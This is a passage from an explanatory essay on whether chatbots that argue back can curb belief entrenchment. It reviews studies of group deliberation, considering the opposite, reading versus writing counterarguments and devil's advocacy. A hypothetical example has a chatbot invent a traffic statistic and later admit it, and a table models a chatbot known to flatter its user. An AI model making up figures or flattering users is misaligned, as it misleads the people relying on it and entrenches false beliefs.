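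When researchers studied the parts of earlier deliberative polls separately, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. This suggests that briefings alone don't produce the changes. But the Dallas results can't separate the effect of meeting opponents from that of the moderators and the rules, because every group had all of them. Participants also spent a weekend with the same dozen strangers, and their feelings towards the other party warmed by 13 or 14 points on a 100-point scale. A chatbot that recites the other party's arguments does not introduce the user to anyone who holds them. Some of the changes had faded at follow-up, though others were visible more than a year later.

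### What happens in mixed groups generally

One event could be a fluke of its topics or its year. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, therefore pooled 21 deliberative polls from Britain, the United States, China, Australia, Bulgaria and the European Union, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Counting each group once for every issue it discussed gave them 2,601 cases. Attitudes run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and they define the polarisation of a group on an issue as

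P = (mean after − mean before) × S,

where S is 1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. P is positive when the group's average moves towards whichever extreme was nearer at the start. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has a P of 0.1, and so does one that goes from 0.4 to 0.3.

P was positive in 45.4% of cases and averaged −0.022, a very slight movement towards the middle, so discussion did not regularly drive groups outwards. A group of 20 that starts at 0.6 would shift by about that much if five members each lowered their answer by 0.1. The typical person's answer moved by about 0.2 in one direction or the other, so the small average shift was not simply due to participants keeping their opinions.

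A group average can hide polarisation in a mixed group. Suppose half the members start at 0.3 and fall to 0.1, while the other half start at 0.8 and rise to 1. The average stays at 0.55 and P is zero, even though both halves have become more extreme. Luskin and colleagues' other measures make this unlikely as a general pattern, because the spread of opinion within the group narrowed in 59.5% of cases, though by very little.

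Luskin and colleagues give a reason not to equate success with moderation. They distinguish the social dynamics of a discussion, such as the wish for approval, from weighing the merits of the arguments. Social dynamics should usually push a group away from the middle. Weighing the merits should move people towards whatever they would think with unlimited information and time, which can lie on either side of where they started. People who have heard only their own side may be too extreme and should moderate. But many others sit near the middle because they have never given the issue much thought, and thinking harder can move them away from it. Luskin and colleagues expect these opposite movements to roughly cancel out, which is close to what they found.

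Almost half of the cases polarised, even with opponents present and every other precaution in place. If the explanation is right, many of those groups had become better informed rather than entrenched. The results cannot confirm this, because nobody can observe what participants would think with unlimited information. They do rule out a strong general drift to the extremes, at least for events of this kind. Like America in One Room, though, the 21 polls gave every group all the features of the format together. Luskin and colleagues suggest that three of these features matter: deliberative polls do not ask for a consensus, they discourage participants from announcing their bottom-line positions, and they assign participants to groups at random. They acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on what each feature does.

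### Like-minded groups with rules

The Finnish researchers Grönlund, Herne and Setälä have come closest to separating the effect of a group's make-up from the effects of its briefing, rules and moderator. In 2012, they kept those three the same for everyone and varied only who was in each group. They measured attitudes to immigration among people in the Turku region with 14 questions, which gave a total score from 0 (most restrictive) to 14 (most permissive). They left out people near the middle and randomly assigned the rest to like-minded groups or to mixed groups with four members from each side. In total, 86 opponents and 121 supporters of immigration took part.

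Each group met for four hours, including lunch. A moderator read out the rules, which were to respect other people's opinions, give reasons for one's own and stay open to different points of view. Otherwise, the moderator stepped in mainly when someone dominated the discussion or withdrew from it. The briefing covered basic facts about migration and left out contentious subjects such as crime and unemployment, so it did not give opponents ready-made arguments for the other side.

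The opponents who met only other opponents became more permissive by 0.67 points, and three weeks later they had moved another 0.42 points in that direction. Like-minded company was therefore not enough to polarise them, although supporters who met only other supporters did become slightly more extreme. Grönlund and colleagues conclude that the procedures of discussion have a strong effect, "perhaps even stronger" than the initial views of the people in the group.

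This result, which has become the standard objection to Sunstein, looks different when compared with the control group, whose members filled in the questionnaires without discussing anything.

| Participants | Before | After | Change | Change in control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents in like-minded groups | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 | +0.50 | +0.17 |
| Opponents in mixed groups | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 | +0.50 | +1.30 |
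| Supporters in like-minded groups | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 | −0.51 | +0.80 |
| Supporters in mixed groups | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 | −0.51 | +0.45 |

In the control group, which had no discussion, supporters and opponents both moved half a point towards the middle. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since people who give unusually strong answers tend to give milder ones when asked again. Relative to that shift, opponents in like-minded groups barely moved, while supporters in like-minded groups became 0.8 points more extreme, which is no longer a slight change. Supporters in mixed groups also ended up more extreme than they would have if they had moved as much as the control group.

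Opponents of immigration who talked only with other opponents still did not polarise, so Sunstein's law failed in one of the two camps. But in both camps, people in like-minded groups ended up further towards their own extreme, relative to where they began, than people in mixed groups did. For opponents, the difference was more than a point. Hearing the other side therefore seems to have had an effect that the rules alone did not.

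By chance, the opponents in mixed groups had started out 0.7 points more hostile, so they had more room to soften. That probably doesn't fully explain the difference, though. Among opponents who scored below 5 at the start, those in mixed groups moved by more than 2 points and those in like-minded groups by a little over 1.2. Opponents with an immigrant in their group also became more permissive than the rest, which hints that who makes an argument may matter as well as its content.

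Learning facts does not seem to explain why like-minded opponents did not become more hostile. Participants answered 43% of the immigration questions correctly before the discussion and 63% afterwards, but those who learned more did not change their opinions more. The groups may instead have been less like-minded than their name suggests. Anyone who scored below 6.7 counted as an opponent, so some members were barely on that side of the scale and may have brought up arguments for immigration. Nobody told participants how the groups had been put together, and people who do not know that everyone agrees with them may argue as if someone in the room disagreed. Some may have played devil's advocate unprompted. Participants may also have been reluctant to voice hostility to immigrants in front of a moderator at a university, although the questionnaires were anonymous and the opponents' views continued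 to soften after they got home.

### The same groups without rules

The 2012 experiment could not show that the rules made the difference, because every group had them. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund tested the effect of the rules in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019). Participants discussed the status of Swedish, which is an official language of Finland although only about 5% of the population speaks it. The researchers again sorted people into a favourable and an unfavourable camp, but this time every group was like-minded. They randomly assigned each group either to have rules and a facilitator or to talk freely. Only the groups that talked freely became more polarised.

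In *Disagreement and Deliberation* (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2021), 202 people in 31 groups talked for about two hours. In the free discussions, a member of the research team sat in the room but stayed passive, so an observer's presence alone cannot explain the difference. All the groups received the same information pack, so having the facts did not stop like-minded people from polarising. This agrees with what Fishkin and colleagues report about people who only read the briefings.

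The rules added no opponents or information, but they did bring in the other side in a way, by making members keep absent opponents in mind. Lindell and colleagues write that the facilitator of a like-minded group encourages people to examine their own arguments critically and to remember that others outside the group disagree and may have good reasons. Without this, members have little cause to ask whether their arguments would persuade anyone who did not already agree. A sceptic about Sunstein could take the result as proof that opposition is unnecessary, and a defender could reply that the facilitator served as a substitute for it.

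The experiment cannot settle that disagreement. Lindell and colleagues state that they tested the rules and the facilitator together, not separately. Written rules might do nothing without someone to enforce them. The experiment also had no mixed groups, so it does not show whether real opponents would have done better than the facilitator. Disputes over other subjects may differ from the one over compulsory Swedish lessons.

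### Moderation that disappears

*Deliberation in Group Decisions* (Jachimowicz and Puppe, 2025) reports an experiment in Karlsruhe that found moderation without a facilitator, a briefing or any rules of discussion. Each of the 216 participants, most of them students, received ten points worth 50 cents each, to keep or to give to a local refugee organisation. They first decided alone, then joined a group of three, chatted anonymously for up to 15 minutes and voted on how much each member would keep. Finally, they decided alone again. Some groups were like-minded (all selfish or all generous in the first round), and others were mixed.

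| Average number of points kept | Alone | Group vote | Alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish people in like-minded groups | 9.04 | 7.19 | 8.58 |
| Selfish people in mixed groups | 8.81 | 6.52 | 8.45 |
| Generous people in like-minded groups | 2.94 | 3.42 | 2.86 |
| Generous people in mixed groups | 3.16 | 3.86 | 3.26 |

Every kind of group moved towards an even split, although the change for generous people in like-minded groups was small enough to be due to chance. Selfish people moderated only slightly more in mixed groups than among other selfish people (2.3 points against 1.9). On its face, this is evidence against the view that hearing the other side prevents polarisation, and it also contradicts the Finnish finding that like-minded groups polarise when they talk freely.

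But the last column shows that once people decided alone again, they went most of the way back to their first-round choices, and the remaining difference was not significant. If the chat had persuaded anybody, the effect should have shown up in these last decisions. Jachimowicz and Puppe suggest that people followed a norm of fairness while others were watching. The chats fit this reading, since they lasted about five minutes on average and appeals to fairness were the most common kind of argument. Social comparison apparently pulled people towards the middle here, because strangers dividing money with a charity win approval for being fair rather than for boldly arguing that they should keep it all.

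The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people behave in a group than about what they believe. Polarisation among the selfish participants would also have been hard to detect, because they were already keeping nine points out of ten and had little room to keep more. The researchers also moved the cutoff between selfish and generous from five points to six after seeing the first decisions, which changed who counted as like-minded. Despite these limitations, the practical lesson for chatbot studies still holds. Researchers need to ask users for their views again later, because someone who concedes a point while the chatbot is pressing her may take it back as soon as she closes the window.

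### Opposition, information or rules

Arranged by who was in the room and how they talked, the experiments leave one important gap.

| | Free discussion | Rules and a facilitator |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | Colorado and the Swedish-language groups: more extreme. Karlsruhe: more moderate until people were alone again | Swedish-language groups: no polarisation. Immigration groups: opponents a little more moderate, supporters a little more extreme |
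| Mixed groups | Karlsruhe: more moderate until people were alone again | Immigration groups: opponents much more moderate, supporters unchanged. America in One Room: parties closer on most of the issues that divided them |

None of these experiments simply let people with opposing beliefs talk to each other. Doing so would most directly test whether hearing the other side is enough to prevent polarisation, and would most closely resemble using a chatbot that just argues back. The Karlsruhe experiment comes closest, but it measured how people divided money.

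Balanced information on its own has the weakest record of the three candidates. The Swedish-language groups polarised despite it, and readers of briefings in earlier deliberative polls hardly changed their minds. Information may still be useful when people take it in. In the bypass example, five new arguments can affect Ana's view only if she absorbs them, and someone with a strong opinion can easily skip half of a leaflet.

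The view that hearing the other side prevents polarisation is partly right. Opposing arguments help, but like-minded people can avoid polarising without opponents present if something makes them give reasons and take absent critics seriously. Enforced discussion rules have the strongest evidence for preventing polarisation, because they did so in the only experiment that randomly varied the rules while keeping group composition the same. Exposure to the other side has the strongest evidence for moving people who already hold extreme views. In the immigration experiment, it moved opponents of immigration over a point further than the same rules did without it. Supporters kept their position when they met the other side, so exposure can't be expected to work equally well on everyone.

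This suggests that a chatbot could act as a facilitator as well as an opponent. It might ask a user for her reasons, or ask what someone who disagreed would say, without ever stating a view of its own. But a facilitator can only work with what the members of a group already know. Even in a like-minded group, one member may half-remember a good objection that the others have missed. Ana is alone and has only her three arguments for the bypass and one against. A chatbot that only enforces good manners in argument cannot draw the other five arguments out of her unless she can work them out herself.

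## The view that people must think through the opposite case themselves

Ana may think of more objections to the bypass if something makes her look for them. Researchers on debiasing, the study of how to reduce systematic errors of judgement, have long recommended this. Giving her the objections might not work, because she supports the bypass and would find fault with them. People do find fault with unwelcome evidence, but it usually shifts their views anyway. In a direct comparison from 2023, reading counterarguments helped people more than writing their own.

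### How people judge unwelcome evidence

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) argued that people with strong opinions accept supporting evidence at face value and examine contrary evidence critically, a habit they called biased assimilation. To test for it, they surveyed 151 Stanford students about the death penalty and chose 48 with firm, consistent views, half in favor and half opposed. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not, along with criticisms of each study and replies to those criticisms.

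*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* reports a replication with 118 people, and its materials show how much such evidence leaves open to interpretation. In one invented study, researchers compare ten pairs of neighbouring states and find that the state with the death penalty has the higher murder rate in eight of them. Critics object that ten other pairs might have given the opposite result. The researchers answer with a second comparison, in which the pattern holds in seven cases out of ten. Supporters of the death penalty can focus on the criticism, while opponents can focus on the researchers' reply.

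The 1979 students rated how well each study had been done, from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study that found deterrence an average of 1.5 and the other −1.6, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. The replication found the same pattern. People also seem to work harder on evidence they dislike. Edwards and Smith found in two experiments (*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, 1996) that people spent longer on arguments against their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and then judged them weaker.

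More worryingly for built-in disagreement, after reading everything, supporters of the death penalty said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to it, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points more hostile. Earlier, when the students had seen only a short statement of each finding, both groups had reported moving towards that finding. They reported moving further towards their existing views only after they had read the details and criticisms. A chatbot that gave a full account of the other side might therefore harden a belief by giving the user more to find fault with.

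But these figures are the students' own estimates of how much they had changed. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* points out that Lord and his colleagues did not ask for the students' attitudes again afterwards. In later experiments, researchers found the same polarisation when they asked people how much they had changed, but not when they compared people's attitudes before and after. If anything, those comparisons showed the two sides moving closer together. Someone who has just written an essay criticising a study may feel firmer in her opinion even though it has not changed.

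The 1979 experiment also had no control group, since everyone read the same two studies. The replication was part of a larger experiment that randomly assigned people different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Each study against deterrence lowered belief in it by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale among the 183 people with the most extreme attitudes to the death penalty, and by about 0.2 points among everyone else. Attitudes to the death penalty itself changed less. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* likewise describes polarisation after mixed evidence as real but infrequent.

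Biased assimilation is well established, and backlash is uncommon. Users will probably underrate a chatbot's counterarguments, but these will still have some effect.

### Imagining the opposite result

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed a remedy. They blamed several biases on a failure to think of possibilities that conflict with what one believes at the moment, so they set out to make people think of them. One of their two experiments dealt with biased assimilation of new evidence on social issues. The other dealt with how people test an impression of someone's personality. (A woman who suspects that a new colleague is shy, for example, may ask him only about the parties he avoided.)

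According to Axt and To's *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (2024), Lord and colleagues asked participants who were judging evidence whether they would have had the same opinion of a study's quality if it had reached the opposite conclusion. A death penalty supporter who dismisses the comparison of neighbouring states has to ask herself whether she would also have dismissed it if the states with the death penalty had had fewer murders. For comparison, Lord and colleagues told other participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

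In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the request to be fair did. That request gives people nothing specific to do, and most people who favour their own side probably think they are already being fair. A wish to please the researchers is also unlikely to explain the result, because the request to be fair made the researchers' aim more obvious. A chatbot that reminds users to keep an open mind is therefore likely to achieve less than one that asks a specific question about the evidence in front of them.

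The experiments offer less support for making users write counterarguments. People following the instruction check whether they are applying the same standard to both sides, which they can do without producing an argument for the other side. Lord and colleagues also got people to consider the opposite by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. So even the best-known evidence for the technique doesn't show that people have to come up with the opposite case themselves, and a chatbot that shows users the other possibility might work in the same way.

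Judging evidence more fairly is also different from changing a belief. The death penalty experiments show that people can learn from a study they rate as poor, and they could presumably also rate a study fairly and keep their opinion.

### Why it might work

Psychologists have several explanations for the technique, and each would lead to a different chatbot.

Thinking through the opposite case may work by making contrary reasons easier to bring to mind. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested this idea on anchoring, in which people's estimates are pulled towards a number they have just seen. They argued that an anchor brings to mind knowledge that fits it, and that listing reasons against the anchor should bring to mind knowledge that doesn't. When experts in a real-world setting listed such reasons, the anchor influenced them less. If this explanation is right, it should not matter much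 whether the reasons come from the user or the chatbot, as long as the user takes them in. A prompt that only asks for reasons would not help users who don't know any.

People may instead average two answers. Suppose a woman thinks a policy is 80% likely to work. A chatbot asks her to imagine the opposite case, which leads her to a second estimate of 30%, and she settles on 55%. This averaging would moderate the views of everyone who used the prompt, including people who had been right. The chatbot would hardly need arguments, since just telling her that others say 30% might work as well.

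Averaging can improve accuracy, though. Axt and To describe an experiment in which people estimated quantities such as the weight of a grand piano. Their estimates were more accurate when they averaged their first guess with the guess of an imagined person who disagreed with them than with the guess of one who agreed. If the piano weighs 400 kg and the first guess is 300, an imagined opponent who says 450 brings the average to 375, while an imagined ally who says 310 brings it only to 305. But an opponent who says 200 makes the estimate worse, because the average falls to 250.

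A third explanation is that thinking about alternatives makes people unsure, and they choose the middle of the scale to express this. In that case, a chatbot's prompt would mainly lower attitude certainty. A study that measured only attitude extremity would record more moderate opinions, even though users had found no reason to prefer the middle position. Lower certainty is still an improvement for people who were too confident. Axt and To cite an experiment in which people became less overconfident about their answers to trivia questions after listing reasons they might be wrong.

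Axt and To also mention that people may judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it. If so, the number of objections a chatbot asks for could matter. If it asks Ana for one objection to the bypass, she thinks of the cost at once and may conclude that the case against it has some merit. If it asks for ten, she gets stuck after two and may conclude that the case is weak. Asking for many objections could then strengthen the belief that the prompt was supposed to weaken. If the chatbot supplied the objections, Ana would not have to struggle to think of them.

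### Where the technique fails

Axt and To call considering the opposite a widely successful strategy, but they describe a limit to a similar strategy, in which people consider any plausible alternative. In one study, participants looked at evidence that showed no connection between a taste for risk and success as a firefighter. Those who had to explain two possible relationships judged the evidence more accurately than those who explained only one. A follow-up suggested that considering an alternative helps only when people find it believable.

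This counts against simple averaging, which should work with any alternative. It also means the technique may do least for people whose beliefs are most entrenched, because they find the alternative hardest to believe. Allan Brooks might have been a better candidate than most because he doubted his own theory, but he needed a way to test it that didn't depend on ChatGPT's opinion.

The technique can also work in only one direction. In the second of two experiments in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, Wong (2024) had 408 people rate a supplier after seeing a high or low past score. The new ratings moved towards the old score, even on other aspects of the supplier's performance. To apply considering the opposite, Wong had some participants give reasons against the old score. Wong recommends this for high scores, but suggests that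 for low scores people first picture the best and worst suppliers at the two ends of the scale. Perhaps people think of faults more easily than merits. If the same is true of beliefs, a chatbot's prompt to consider the opposite would be better at reducing a user's enthusiasm for a business plan than at correcting unwarranted pessimism about one.

*What happened and what proves you wrong?* reports a study in a police setting, where researchers encouraged some of the 293 participants to try to falsify their own beliefs, some to focus on the evidence rather than on a particular suspect, and some to do both. None of these instructions made participants more accurate about the guilt of an innocent suspect. More than 95% passed the attention checks, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suggest that the instructions may have been too brief, or so demanding that people fell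 back on intuition. People told to look for disproof may also not know which fact in the case would provide it. Similarly, in Batista and Griffiths's number game, most players whose guesses the chatbot disproved still never found the rule.

Asking people to explain their own side does not seem to be a substitute for having them think through the opposite case. An influential 2013 experiment reported that people took less extreme political positions after trying to explain step by step how a complex policy works, apparently because they noticed how little they knew. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three preregistered replication attempts, with 306, 405 and 343 people, that did not reproduce the effect. So a Socratic chatbot that only asks users how their own proposals would work may not make their views less extreme. To get users to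 consider the opposite, it also has to ask how a proposal might fail.

### Writing counterarguments or reading them

Designers have to decide whether the user or the chatbot should produce the counterarguments. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, compared the two options, which they call counter-explanation and counter-speech. Their 366 participants, mostly from the UK, rated whether risk-taking firefighters are more successful than cautious ones on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no connection and higher scores meant that risk-takers do better. Participants then read about a study that found risk-takers more successful, with two case histories, and soon afterwards learned that all of it was invented.

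Their opinions should then have gone back to where they started, but for 251 of them this did not happen. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. One explanation is that people work out for themselves why a claim might be true, and still have those reasons when the evidence is gone. Belief perseverance is close to belief entrenchment, because the new opinion is no longer warranted.

Siebert and Siebert randomly assigned participants to one of four tasks. The first group saw one argument for the opposite claim, that cautious firefighters do better, and had to write at least three. The second group read three such arguments, and the instructions asked them to think about these and look for more. A third group read a short explanation of belief perseverance with an example, and a control group filled in an unrelated questionnaire. These are the averages for the 251 people who had held on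 to the false belief:

| Task | Start | After the retraction | After the task | Effect compared with control (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote counterarguments | 4.01 | 5.33 | 4.78 | 0.43 |
| Read counterarguments | 3.99 | 5.40 | 3.87 | 1.36 |
| Read about the bias | 3.97 | 5.32 | 4.73 | 0.44 |
| Unrelated questionnaire | 4.06 | 5.27 | 5.25 | |

Writing counterarguments removed about two fifths of the remaining bias. Reading them removed all of it on average. Participants who read them ended slightly below their starting point, but that difference could be due to chance. These results are strong evidence against the idea that people must produce the opposite case themselves.

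This is weaker evidence that reading is in itself better than writing. The readers were given three finished arguments and invited to think of others, so they had more material, and some may have both read arguments and thought of their own. Siebert and Siebert suggest that the writers may not have made the effort, or may have found arguments hard to produce, but they measured neither. If a user could think of three good arguments herself, they might work as well as three supplied ones.

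The readers' return to their starting point may also make the method look more effective than it was. They could have kept the reasons they had built around the false study, with the new arguments only offsetting them. In that case, five arguments instead of three might have moved them well past 4.

The subject matter probably also favoured reading. Few people already have a view on firefighters' attitudes to risk, so participants had little reason to look for flaws in the counterarguments. Siebert and Siebert (2024), in *Enhancing misinformation correction*, then turned to whether companies do better when employees work remotely, a subject on which most participants did have an opinion. Of 876 people, 364 kept some of a false belief after the retraction. This time the counterarguments were real, with links to their sources.

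Reading the counterarguments removed about two thirds of the remaining bias, an effect of 1.02 standard deviations compared with the control group. Reading about belief perseverance had an effect of 0.63, and doing both had an effect of 1.45, which removed almost all of the bias. Arguments that only cast doubt on the original claim did not differ detectably in effect from arguments that supported the opposite one. This is useful for a chatbot, which often has grounds to doubt a belief but no better one to offer.

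Only the 2023 firefighter experiment supports the advantage of reading counterarguments over writing them, because the 2024 experiment had no group that wrote its own. The later paper describes both counter-speech and training about the bias as more effective than writing, but in the 2023 results training and writing did equally well. Both experiments measured opinions within a single session, so they could not test whether the effects of arguments that people produce themselves would last longer.

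### Two conversations about the bypass

Suppose Ana rates the bypass's effect on traffic at 4 out of 7, where 4 means no difference. A chatbot tells her that a similar road cut traffic in a nearby town by 40%, and she moves to 5.3. The chatbot then admits that it made the figure up. She stays at 5.3 because she has already explained the figure to herself by reasoning that lorries would no longer need the high street.

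In one version of what follows, the chatbot asks Ana for three reasons why the town might end up with more traffic. It gives her an example, that an easier drive may tempt people off the train. She writes that new housing might follow the road and, after some thought, that shoppers from other villages might start driving in. She can't think of a third reason. If the 2023 results carry over, she ends at about 4.8, less convinced than she was but still influenced by a made-up figure.

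In the other version, the chatbot gives Ana all three reasons, explains each in a sentence and asks whether she can think of more. Based on the 2023 figures, she would return to about 4. Based on the 2024 figures, she would return to about 4.5, which is probably the better estimate because she has cared about the bypass for some time. She may well object that the town could refuse permission for new housing, since biased assimilation would lead her to look for such a reply. This objection would weaken the argument but not necessarily cancel it.

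The two forms can also be combined. The chatbot could ask her for one or two reasons, few enough that she doesn't get stuck, and then add those she missed. It could wait until she brings it a traffic survey that favours the bypass to ask the 1984 question, whether she would have trusted the same survey if it had found no benefit.

The counterarguments that people read in 2023 worked even though they came from the same researchers who had just told those people that the firefighter study was invented. Ana might be wary of arguments from a chatbot that has just admitted to making something up, but they could still work on her.

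## The view that assigned disagreement is weaker than sincere dissent

If Ana had switched on a devil's advocate mode, she would have known that the chatbot would object to the bypass whatever its merits. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, argues that people think harder when they face someone who really believes the opposite, and that someone they know is playing a part doesn't have this effect, even with the same arguments. Her experiments support her claim about how people think, but research on business decisions suggests that assigned disagreement is still better than none.

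The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood and abolished the traditional position in 1983. When it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it heard from Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had already called her a fraud. The Church decided his argument was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects he led the Church to examine the evidence better. She holds that sincere dissent widens people's thinking even when the dissenter is wrong.

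### The same words with and without a role

Nemeth describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, which she began in 1998, groups of four sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed by computer how much to award an injured person for pain and suffering. They chose from eight ranges, the highest being over $525,000, and everyone started below $150,000. The messages each participant saw were scripted. Two of the other members seemed to agree with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued for a high award out of conviction, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter used identical arguments.

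Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate thought of more reasons for their original position than the sincere dissenter's group did. Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate helps people convince themselves that they were right all along. This comparison doesn't establish that, because showing that the advocate made people more one-sided would require comparing them with the group that heard no dissent.

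Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then asked whether a devil's advocate would do better if the group knew what she thought. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every group. In one version she was a sincere dissenter. In the other three she had been asked to play devil's advocate, and the group knew she believed what she was arguing, knew she believed the opposite, or did not know what she believed. Only the groups with the sincere dissenter went on to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ on any measure.

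The advocate who believed her own arguments held the same opinion as the sincere dissenter and used the same words. Everyone knew she meant them, yet the experimenter's request that she play the role was enough to remove the benefit. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a role because they cannot hope to change her mind. Nemeth also thinks that a role hides the courage it takes to disagree with a group.

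These experiments isolated the effect of the role well, but they measured thoughts and solutions. A participant could list five good points for each side and still award $100,000, so the results do not show that sincere dissent makes people revise their beliefs.

### Groups choosing what to read

Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied something closer to entrenchment in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002). They asked whether groups that favour one option look mainly for information that supports it. They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three members had individually preferred the same option, while in others one had preferred a different option from the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate.

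In *Confirmation bias in group information seeking and its implications for decision making*, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) review their research on groups of two to seven people. They report that devil's advocates reduced the bias towards one-sided information seeking, but by less than members who really preferred another option. Confidence explained an important part of this difference, presumably because groups that felt less sure of their favourite were more willing to read the case against it.

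The difference may have arisen because the mixed groups had better arguments to draw on, rather than because their dissent was sincere. Someone who already prefers another option brings her own reasons for it, while a devil's advocate has to think of some on the spot. Nemeth's scripts rule out this explanation for her own results, but not for those of the mixed groups.

The two kinds of dissent may also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups of three repeatedly divide money between two alternatives to see whether they would persist with a losing choice. Groups with mixed views persisted less when they also used a devil's advocate. Perhaps the procedure gave members who already had doubts a reason to voice them.

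### Why business researchers recommend it

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled the earlier experiments on devil's advocacy. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that the technique improved group performance compared with unchallenged expert advice. Dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also has to propose an alternative plan, improved it too.

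*Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, though there was more ill feeling among their members. The groups did a hidden profile task, in which each member knows different facts and the group can find the best option only by combining them.

These findings are compatible with Nemeth's because the studies made different comparisons. The business researchers asked whether a devil's advocate is better than no opposition, and Nemeth asked whether one is as good as a real opponent. Nemeth's comparison matters more for a company that could invite a real critic to the meeting. But a person alone with a chatbot usually has no real opponent, and the realistic alternative to built-in disagreement is a chatbot that agrees with her.

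A chatbot might also avoid some of the problems people have when assigned to disagree. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a book on group decisions, argues that assigned advocates often fail to press their case because they have little to gain by winning. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) adds that people struggle to argue convincingly for what they don't believe, and that colleagues may dislike them for constantly objecting. A chatbot has no standing in the group to lose, but if Nemeth is right about courage, that also makes its dissent less impressive.

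### What a disagreement is worth as evidence

There is also a simpler reason to discount a devil's advocate, which the earlier calculation of repeated agreement can illustrate. Five agreements had taken the woman with the memory supplement to odds of 32 to 1 that it worked. Suppose she expects the chatbot to agree 80% of the time if the supplement works and 40% of the time if it does not. She then expects it to disagree 20% and 60% of the time respectively, so disagreement is three times as likely if her belief is false. When the chatbot does disagree, Bayes' rule gives

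new odds = old odds × P(disagree | true) / P(disagree | false) = 32 × 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 11.

One disagreement therefore cuts her odds to about 11 to 1, or 91%. She would need four, each based on a new reason, to think the supplement probably didn't work.

Now suppose she has switched on devil's advocate mode and knows that the chatbot will disagree regardless. Disagreement is equally likely whether her belief is true or false, so her odds should stay at 32 to 1 unless the chatbot's arguments give her a reason to change them.

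| Chatbot (invented figures) | Disagrees if the belief is true | Disagrees if it is false | Odds after one disagreement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its own assessment | 20% | 60% | 11 to 1 | 91% |
| Always plays devil's advocate | 100% | 100% | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| Flatters, and the user knows it | 2% | 20% | 3 to 1 | 76% |

The flatterer's disagreement is the most informative because it rarely disagrees with a true belief. The user would have to reach odds of 32 to 1 some other way, since a known flatterer's agreement is weak evidence. The value of disagreement as evidence depends on how much more often a chatbot disagrees with false beliefs than with true ones, so a feature that makes a chatbot disagree automatically makes its disagreement uninformative.

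A devil's advocate's weak arguments can even count in favour of a belief. If a capable chatbot looks for the best objection to the supplement and finds only a weak one, the woman may reasonably become more confident in it. Good arguments therefore matter more in this mode than in ordinary conversation, and the mode may backfire when there are none.

This calculation does not explain all of Nemeth's results. If people discounted a devil's advocate only because her disagreement was uninformative, they should have taken her more seriously when they knew she believed her own arguments. In the 2001 experiment, they apparently did not. This suggests that people discount the role itself, although the comparison is loose because the experiment counted solutions and did not measure beliefs. A chatbot whose assessment really goes against the user's opinion might therefore have less influence if it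 presents that assessment in devil's advocate mode.

### AI devil's advocates in groups

Researchers have tested AI devil's advocates mostly in groups. An early study, *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), added one to groups that were predicting risks. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, the devil's advocate led the groups to examine the information more carefully and improved their decisions under some conditions.

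Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, studied groups in which one member had reason to keep quiet. They divided 48 Koreans into 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and told the juniors that the seniors would decide whether they got a bonus. The instructions encouraged seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bold one. Each group chose an employee to promote and a business partner, spending 20 minutes on each choice, with the AI present for only one of the tasks. After about every eight messages, the AI (based on GPT-4o) summarised the emerging majority opinion, expressed sympathy with it and raised a gentle objection, usually as a question.

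| Average rating (1–7) | Juniors without AI | Juniors with AI | Seniors without AI | Seniors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in speaking up | 3.67 | 4.08 | 5.94 | 6.17 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.92 | 4.68 | 5.50 | 5.84 |
| Satisfaction with the decision | 4.08 | 4.96 | 5.72 | 6.19 |
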